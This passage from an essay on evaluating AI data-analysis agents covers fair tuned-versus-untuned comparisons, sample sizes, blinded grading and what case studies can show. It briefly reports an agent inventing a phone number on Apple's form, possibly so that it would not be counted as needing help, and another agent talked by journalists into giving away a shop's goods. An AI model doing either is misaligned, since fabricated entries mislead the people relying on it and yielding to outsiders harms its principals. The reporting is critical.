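2. Freeze both agents. The testers save the exact prompts, code, settings and model version, and use the same model in both. If the tuned agent has a newer model, the test will credit the tuning with the model's improvement. If the company can fix its agent after seeing early results, the hospital's analyses become development tasks.

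3. Draw the tasks afterwards, at random, from work that the tuners have not seen. Requests that arrive after the freeze are safest. This prevents the company from tuning to the test, and the random draw prevents either side from choosing favourable cases. More questions from the spreadsheet benchmark would not do, because the claim is about a different kind of work. If a task turns out to be faulty, the testers should drop it before anyone knows which agent failed it.

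4. Run both agents on every task, several times, with equal limits on time, tokens and attempts. Otherwise an apparent gain from tuning may come from extra computation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found that simply retrying failed programs with more randomness was about as accurate as the best elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. The testers also need a rule for crashes. In their Terminal-Bench experiments, Wang and colleagues counted a crashed run as a failure even when the testing system was at fault.

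5. Have experts grade the reports without knowing which agent wrote them. A grader who expects the tuned agent to be better may give it the benefit of the doubt. House style can give an agent away, so the testers should put all reports in one format, and at the end ask the graders to guess the agent. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

6. Record every human intervention, including hints, restarts and answers to the agent's questions. Otherwise the agent gets credit for an analyst's work. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A bare count is not enough. In the reproduction study by Nadgir and colleagues, people's help ranged from a small suggestion to redirecting the agent after a major error.

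7. Report rescues and breakages as well as the average, which can hide losses for some users. The testers should also compare two runs of the untuned agent with each other, to measure how many occur by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

### Isolating the effect of tuning

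Suppose that in all three cases below, the tuned agent scores 80% on the benchmark and 60% on the hospital's analyses, while the untuned agent scores 65% on the benchmark. The tuned agent's 20-point drop is not enough on its own to show overfitting.

| Case | Untuned agent, hospital | Tuned agent, hospital | Effect of tuning, benchmark | Effect of tuning, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain carries over | 45% | 60% | +15 | +15 |
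| The gain vanishes | 60% | 60% | +15 | 0 |
| The gain reverses | 68% | 60% | +15 | −8 |

The hospital should use the tuned agent in the first case and the untuned one in the last, but the only way to tell these cases apart is to run the untuned agent on the hospital's analyses.

The hospital can make its choice from the last column alone. It needs the benchmark column to check whether the company's advertised gain predicts the gain on real work. For this check, the testers should rerun both frozen agents on the benchmark, because the scores the company recorded during tuning probably include some luck.

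Equal gains in percentage points may not be equivalent improvements. A rise from 65% to 80% removes 43% of the failures, while a rise from 45% to 60% removes 27%, so it helps to publish all four scores along with the differences.

### How many analyses the test needs

On each task, the difference between the agents is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a breakage and 0 if they agree. Let $D$ be the share of tasks on which they disagree and $g$ the true average difference. The per-task difference has variance $D - g^2$, so the standard error of the average over $n$ independent tasks is $\sqrt{(D-g^2)/n}$.

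The usual standard for planning a test is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. To meet it, $g$ has to be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Squaring and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(D - g^2)}{g^2}.$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for comparing two models on the same questions.

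| True difference | $D = 0.15$ | $D = 0.25$ | $D = 0.31$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | impossible | 41 tasks | 53 |
| 10 points | 110 | 190 | 240 |
| 5 points | 460 | 780 | 970 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,200 | 2,700 |

One case is impossible because the average difference can't be larger than the share of tasks on which the agents disagree.

The disagreement rate of 0.31 comes from CORE-Bench v1.1. Nadgir and colleagues found that CORE-Agent and OpenCode, both running Claude Opus 4.5, disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks, although each solved 32. A tuned agent usually has more in common with its untuned version than these two harnesses, which come from different developers, have with each other. A rate of 0.25 therefore seems a reasonable guess for the hospital, which can replace it with a measured value after a small pilot.

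Running both agents on the same analyses greatly reduces the number of analyses needed. If each agent had its own analyses and both solved about 60%, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 per agent, or 760 in all, instead of 190.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but ten requests about the same infection records are not, because one mistake in reading those records can make all ten answers wrong. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for this dependence.

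Running the same tasks many times does not remove the need for more tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a two-point difference, but those runs measure performance only on those 500 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

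### When only 20 analyses are available

A smaller hospital might have only 20 suitable analyses. At $D = 0.25$, the agents would disagree on about five of them. The formula requires 24 tasks even if every disagreement favours the same agent, so a test with 20 would fall short of the usual standard.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test for samples this small. This version ignores the tasks on which the agents agree and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest so unevenly. Five rescues and no breakages give a p-value of 0.03, which is below the 5% threshold, but four rescues and one breakage give 0.22. In one of the paper's medical examples, the condition of eight out of 21 children changed after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other, which gave a p-value of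 0.039.

Repeating runs on each analysis can reduce the standard error, but only up to a point. For a 10-point difference at $D = 0.25$, the variance is 0.24. Suppose 0.15 of it comes from variation between runs and 0.09 from real differences in how much tuning helps each analysis. With 20 analyses, five runs per agent on each analysis lower the standard error from 11 points to 7.7. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.7, because the 0.09 would remain. Treating the 100 pairs of runs as 100 separate analyses would give a standard error of 4.9 points, which is much too small.

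Partial credit can also make a small test more informative. In *FrontierScience* (2026), graders mark research answers out of ten and count seven or more as a success, so an answer that improves from two to six still counts as a failure. If the hospital compares average marks instead, and the difference between the agents has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across analyses, the standard error of the average difference with 20 analyses is 5.6 points. However, marks for tidy work can raise an agent's average even if no more of its reports are fit to use.

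Grouping the analyses by type can show where the breakages occur, though it adds no data. The hospital should choose the groups before the runs, or it may mistake noise for a pattern. If difficult questions about causes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the hospital's work, the hospital should also weight each group by its usual share of that work.

Finally, the hospital can make a narrower claim, such as "the tuned agent did better on these 20 reports". This may be enough if it produces the same 20 reports every month. Those reports are then close to the whole population, and the hospital can answer most of its question with repeated runs on several months of data. Reading a few runs closely can also be useful, but as a case study rather than an estimate of a success rate.

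### Grading when several answers are defensible

A hospital manager asks whether a new cleaning schedule reduced infections. One sound analysis compares the months before and after the change, adjusting for patient numbers, and another compares wards that adopted the schedule with wards that didn't. If the two give different estimates, as they may, a grader who checks reports against a single reference figure would fail at least one of them.

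A better approach is to have experts write a rubric before either agent runs. The rubric would list what any sound analysis must do, such as use one definition of infection throughout, and leave the method open. *Into the Unknown* (2026) provides some support for this. Scientists wrote rubrics before seeing any AI-generated papers, and scores based on those rubrics later matched the scientists' own verdicts in all 41 judgements of whether a paper had done what they asked. The scores matched less well on matters of taste, such as whether a paper led the reader through its findings.

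Experts will still write different rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders of business cases wrote rubrics averaging 10.7 items, with lengths that differed by 3.6 items between graders. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) also reports confirmed errors in some expert rubrics, and three financial analysts who compared rubrics without knowing their source preferred machine-written ones. The hospital should therefore have at least two experts grade each report, let them accept a sound method that the rubric missed, and apply any correction to both agents' reports before revealing which agent wrote which.

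Using a language model as the grader is cheaper but riskier. For *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, an expert checked a model's grading of 20 runs. The model passed 27% of the rubric items that the expert had failed and failed 7% of those the expert had passed. If $p$ is the true share of items passed, such a grader reports

$$0.93p + 0.27(1-p) = 0.27 + 0.66p.$$

A real difference of 10 points between two agents would then appear as 6.6 points. This assumes that the grader makes the same errors with both agents. If tuning has taught one agent to write more persuasive reports, the grader may be more lenient with that agent, and the worse agent could even score higher.

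*Grading the Grader* (2026) recommends checking automated grades of data analyses against human ones, to separate grading errors from the agent's errors. The graders also need the record of each run, since an agent can reach the right figure by luck. In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026), the grade is the median score from three language models that read the full record. An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for grading. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%.

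### Answers the agent can find, and data that must stay private

An agent might copy figures from last month's report in a shared folder, or find the hospital's infection rate in published national statistics. New requests reduce this risk. The testers can also remove finished reports from the folders and block web access for both agents. But the hospital's analysts look things up, so a test without the web may be unrealistic. If so, the testers can allow web access and have the graders check where each figure came from.

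Patient records usually can't go to the company that tuned the agent. The simplest solution is to install both frozen agents on the hospital's own system, where its staff can run them, grade the reports and release only the counts. But an agent that calls a model over the internet sends the model's provider whatever it reads, so the hospital needs either a model it can run itself or a contract that covers patient data. Simulated records avoid the problem but may lack the odd gaps and changed definitions that make real records difficult.

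The company may also want to keep its prompts secret from the hospital. A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the computer's owner. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test across two organisations, which used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's. The method is still new, and I expect most hospitals would find a contract easier.

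A hospital could instead give its data to a trusted third party. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. Data owners can contribute datasets and tasks, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But the records would still have to leave the hospital, and the programme tests models, so it would not compare a tuned harness with an untuned one.

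### Reading the hospital's results

Suppose the large hospital draws 200 analyses and runs each agent three times on each one. It decides beforehand that a loss of more than five points would matter. It also reruns both agents on the 200 benchmark questions.

| Tasks | Untuned | Tuned | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 66% | 78% | +12 |
| Hospital | 60% | 57% | −3 |

In the first run of each agent on the hospital's analyses, the tuned agent succeeded on 22 that the untuned agent failed (rescues) and failed 28 on which the untuned agent succeeded (breakages). Two runs of the untuned agent disagreed with each other on 36 analyses, so most of the 50 disagreements between the agents are probably noise. Averaging each agent's three runs removes some of this noise and gives a 95% interval of about −8 to +2 points for the effect of tuning on the hospital's work.

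The adaptation gap is 15 points, with an interval of about 8 to 22, so the benchmark overstated what the hospital would gain. The interval for the hospital's own work includes both zero and a loss of more than five points. The test therefore doesn't establish whether tuning did harm, but the hospital has no reason to pay extra for the tuned agent.

The groups that it chose in advance give the company something to work on.

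| Type of analysis | Number | Rescues | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update, complete records | 90 | 12 | 6 |
| New question, complete records | 60 | 7 | 7 |
| Any question, missing records | 50 | 3 | 15 |

A split of 3 to 15 would rarely occur by chance, even allowing for the three groups the hospital looked at. The run records show that the tuned agent was replacing blanks with zeros because its prompt contained a rule that had worked on the spreadsheet questions. The company can remove the rule, but it will need new analyses to test the revised agent, because these 200 prompted the revision.

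## What case studies can and cannot show

A test like the hospital's takes about 200 real analyses, two frozen agents and a team of graders. Developers often offer evidence that is easier to gather. They report a good benchmark score, followed by a few real analyses in which the agent did well, and conclude that the agent generalizes.

Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford, is a prominent example. Stanford University (2026) reports that more than 10,000 labs use a prototype. To build the agent, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 2,500 recent biology papers and extract the tools, software and databases that the research required. The agent has 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It picks the ones it needs for a request, writes a plan and carries it out in code.

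On LAB-Bench questions about biological databases, Biomni scored 74.4%, compared with 40.8% for a general coding agent and 74.7% for human experts. On eight other kinds of task, such as diagnosing rare diseases, it beat the coding agent by an average of 43% in relative terms. Huang, Zhang and colleagues say Biomni generalizes "without any task-specific prompt tuning".

That claim covers the prompts but not the rest of the harness. The researchers used 45 LAB-Bench questions to refine the agent's tools and database connections before testing it on 315 others, which is a form of benchmark tuning. They report no such changes for the eight other kinds of task, so those results are better evidence that the agent can handle new work.

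They also invited scientists to try Biomni on their own research questions, and they describe three case studies.

| Case | Material | Reported result | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable sensors | 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from 30 people | Temperature rises after meals, by 2.19°C on average | The scientist's judgement |
| Developing skeleton | Gene activity in 336,162 cell nuclei | Known regulators found again, three others proposed | Earlier research, for the known regulators |
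| Cloning | A plan for inserting a DNA sequence into a plasmid | A complete laboratory protocol | A laboratory experiment, in which both colonies tested had the right sequence |

The cloning case is the most convincing because the experiment could have failed. The sensor case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a real analysis succeeded. Biomni reported temperature rises of up to 15.56°C after meals, far more than core body temperature can rise from eating. A skin sensor might record such a jump when its wearer puts it on or gets into a warm bed, so some of the rises may have been unrelated to food. Huang, Zhang and colleagues interpret the variation between participants as a difference in metabolism. According to epocrates, a medical information service, Biomni's makers stress that a scientist has to verify its work.

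### Selection and comparison

In their account of the cases, Huang, Zhang and colleagues don't say how many scientists they invited or how many questions those scientists tried, and they report no failures. This matters because a mediocre agent can easily produce three successful cases. If an agent succeeds on only 30% of real questions and ten scientists try one question each, there is a 62% chance of at least three successes.

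It is also unclear whether a simpler agent would have managed the same cases. In the cloning case, blinded reviewers compared Biomni's answers to ten design tasks with those of a plain language model, a trainee and an experienced researcher. They judged Biomni's answers to be as good as the experienced researcher's. The sensor and skeleton cases had no comparison.

*BIABench*, a benchmark of biological image analysis, ran six agents on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Biomni, an agent with many biological tools, averaged 0.57 out of 1, and three general-purpose coding agents averaged 0.58 to 0.65. A general-purpose agent had the best score, or shared it, on 14 of the 16 tasks. The test was somewhat unfair to Biomni, because its developers list image data as a future direction. But it shows that an agent with biological tools can succeed at a biological task for reasons other than those tools.

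*Speak to a Protein* (2025) similarly tests an agent for studying protein structures with one benchmark and two case studies. It reports that the agent scored 78.5% on 50 bioinformatics questions, compared with 65.3% for Claude Code. The developers read this as a sign that the agent's design transfers well beyond structural biology. However, the agent used GPT-5.4 and Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agent's design from that of the model.

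### How little three successes prove

Suppose an agent succeeds in all $k$ of its cases, and the cases are independent. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $p^k$. The lowest rate compatible with the result, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

Three successes in three tries are compatible with a success rate as low as 37%. An agent with that rate fails on almost two thirds of real questions, but it would still succeed in all three cases one time in twenty. Similarly, two failures in two tries are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, which is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^2 = 0.05$.

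| Number of cases | If all succeed, the true rate could be as low as | If all fail, it could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

These limits hold only if the developer chose the cases at random from the work in question and reports all of them. If the developer picked the three cases because they went well, the true rate could be far below 37%.

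Picking the best run of each case has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. In *BIABench*, scores differed by more than 0.2 across three identical runs for 40% of agent-task pairs. Five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other on their best runs, but their worst runs differed by up to 0.18. Showing only the best run therefore hides most of the difference between a reliable agent and an unreliable one.

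### Showing that something is possible

One success is enough to show that an agent can do something at all. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. For this test, the first in a project called CRUX, they chose a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork than the coding: obtaining certificates, hosting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and gave it a virtual Mac and its own accounts.

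The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

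The records of the run show behavior that can't be seen from the outcome alone. The agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to do so. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, so Apple's approval is only a rough sign of quality.

Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of test an open-world evaluation. An agent attempts a long, messy, real task once or a few times, and people may help with incidental obstacles and then read closely what the agent did. The researchers defend the method by arguing that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Scores may be too high because developers can optimize for any task precise enough to grade automatically. They can also be too low, because an agent that gets stuck on a CAPTCHA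 fails the whole task. An open-world evaluation aims to find the limit of what agents can do with enough money and help. App stores can use that information to prepare for automated spam, even if the agent would usually fail. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

Kapoor and colleagues also list many limits of these evaluations. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and what an agent can find on the internet changes over time. Grading requires experts, who may miss things in records that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. When people help an agent, it is harder to tell what the agent achieved itself. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also accept that these evaluations can't rank agents, because one agent's results can vary more between runs than two agents' results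 differ from each other. For the same reason, we would learn very little about the effect of tuning from running a tuned and an untuned agent once each.

The app-store test is also limited as evidence of transfer, because the set-up was rehearsed on the same task. Kapoor and colleagues held two rehearsals, which stopped just before submission, and used them to fix faults in the set-up. This was sensible, since a broken tool would have spoiled an expensive run, but it means the final test's success doesn't show how the set-up would do on an unrehearsed task.

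### Finding out how an agent failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used case studies to examine failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a research paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

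The case studies used two papers, one on controlling a language model's personality traits and one on detecting when a model that predicts from tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing set-ups without help. People intervened to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings and, when none helped, concluded that no such method could. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as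 the human reviewers, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had an independent 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so the result hardly counts against that forecast.

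The evidence about how the agents failed is stronger, because the records show each decision. Kirgis and colleagues also reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for a proper experiment or writing. It again made no original contribution, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

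Close reading has its own weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues disagree with one another about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had simply fixed on an early idea. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the core team discloses that it is known for doubting forecasts of imminent runaway AI progress. A reader may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For *BIABench*, an expert rated how well agents had carried out 20 analyses, and the ratings had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the accuracy of the results. Reading the records seems more useful for explaining a known failure than for discovering one.

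### Twenty-seven runs on one dataset

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes a pilot study of one dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covering 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. The researchers compared the agent's work with a published analysis of the same data. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes and at three levels of instruction, repeating each combination three times for a total of 27 runs. Depending on the level, the agent proposed research questions, planned and ran its own analysis, or ran one that the researchers had planned.

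Some errors were identical across runs. When the agent made its own plan, all six runs in two of the modes selected 5,794 eyes for the first analysis instead of 5,978, because the code left out values exactly on a boundary. An analyst with no reference figure would probably take the six matching answers as a sign that the number was correct.

The agent's code also sometimes departed from a good plan. One of the best plans excluded the number of injections from the main statistical model, but the agent's code included it. Giving the agent the researchers' plan corrected its count of eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished. But the agent kept adding the injection count, although the plan ruled it out and explained why. In four of those eight runs, it clearly underestimated how much good vision at the start of treatment helps recovery, with a hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43.

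The researchers rated eight of 17 written summaries as fully satisfactory, seven as having minor problems and two as having serious ones. In one of the worst, a coding error reversed the direction of an effect, and the agent confidently described the result as a paradox.

The pilot shows that a sound plan can still lead to unsound code. It doesn't give an error rate for clinical data analysis, because all 27 runs used the same dataset, which people had already cleaned. Agreement with the published analysis also doesn't prove that a run was right, because the researchers found that the published model violated one of its own statistical assumptions and didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient.

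### The effect of a changed prompt

None of the original runs at Moorfields tested the statistical assumptions. When the researchers added an instruction to run such checks, the agent did so in 17 of 18 runs. This is good evidence that the instruction works on that dataset, because the comparison includes runs without it. It doesn't show whether the instruction would improve analyses of other data, where the effect can vary enormously from one case to the next.

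*BIABench* tested an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with either a brief request or a detailed protocol written by an expert. With the protocol, the agent's score for tracking bacteria rose from 0.32 to 0.94, but its score for counting cells fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The average over all 16 tasks rose by 0.01. A case study of either task alone would have misled a developer about how much the protocol helps or hurts overall.

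Editing a harness in response to one case carries the same risk. Before their main experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness using the records of two pilot runs. It swapped rules throughout the harness based on a single example, and none of the changes seemed to address the basic problems.

Running the untuned agent on the same cases helps, but a few cases are still too few to estimate an average. If the tuned agent succeeds on three analyses and the untuned one fails on all three, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Repeated runs can still establish what happened in a single case, as Lehmann and Vahdati's fresh runs on puzzle games did.

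### When one case supports a general conclusion

Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that how much a single case can prove depends on which case is chosen. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful firms probably would too. Flyvbjerg calls a case chosen this way a critical case.

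The same reasoning could apply to tuning. Suppose a developer tunes an agent on one city's home-sales records and finds no gain on a neighbouring city's records, which have the same columns. A gain on hospital data would then be surprising. The developer would still need enough analyses and runs to be sure there was no gain on the neighbouring city's records.

The shadow evaluations resemble a critical case in that the agents failed despite an advantage they would lack on a new question. Kirgis and colleagues had already run pilots on the same two papers and changed the agents' instructions in response. But the agents were held to the standard of a top conference, so their failure doesn't imply that they would fail at more routine research.

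Choosing a critical case requires knowing in advance which cases are easy, and Flyvbjerg admits that he once got this wrong. He studied the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there. He reasoned that if powerful interests could defeat planning in Aalborg, they could defeat it anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he realized that the local business lobby was unusually strong too.

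This mistake is probably even easier to make with agents. In *BIABench*, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97 on a task the benchmark's developers rated hard, tracking bacteria through a long time-lapse recording, but 0.59 on one they rated easy, counting cells. A person who could do the first would almost certainly manage the second, but we can't assume the same of an agent.

Robert Yin's standard textbook, *Case Study Research*, distinguishes between generalizing to a population and generalizing to a theory. A few cases aren't a sample, so they can't support conclusions about a population, but they can support a theory if researchers choose them as they would choose experiments, with some cases where the theory predicts the same result and others where it predicts a different one. For example, one theory is that the rule "treat blanks as no" helps only where a blank does mean no.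 A good test would be to run the tuned and untuned agents several times on two datasets, one where blanks mean no and one where they don't. This wouldn't show how often a company will encounter either kind of data.

Critics also object that researchers pick and interpret cases to confirm what they already believe. Flyvbjerg replies that people who study a case in depth typically report having to give up their first ideas. The shadow evaluations partly support him, because nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, and the agents didn't. His reply is less persuasive when a developer writes about its own product, because the developer can leave out a case that went badly. Outsiders often choose harder cases. In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic. Anthropic advertised a profit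 each week in the second phase, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving everything away.

### Reporting a case

A case study is much more informative if readers know how the developer found the case, so the developer should describe the rule for choosing cases and list every case attempted, including the failures. Developers can avoid hand-picking by drawing cases from a log of real requests. Scripps AI Enablement describes BiomniBench, a benchmark whose task categories come from 32,014 queries people sent to Biomni.

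The developer should also decide beforehand what would count as success. Kapoor and colleagues describe a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that Claude agents wrote for about $20,000. Admirers said the agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics said the compiler fell well below professional standards. Both could be right, because nobody had specified what the project was meant to test. Asking coworkers for predictions before the run, as Kirgis and colleagues did, makes it harder to reinterpret the result later.

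Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost and any human help, and publishing the full records so that others can check the interpretation. They suggest having a second agent watch the run for problems such as the invented phone number. For data analysis, the records should include the code. The Moorfields researchers recommend comparing the statistical formula in the code with the plan, since an error there may not show in the results.

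If a case study is meant to show transfer, the developer can rehearse on a different task of similar length, freeze the agent and only then start the case. The developer should report every run of the case, including the worst.

Finally, a case study should include an untuned agent for comparison. Biomni finished the skeleton analysis in just over five hours. Giving the same instructions to a plain coding agent would have been easy and would have helped show whether Biomni's 150 specialized tools made any difference.
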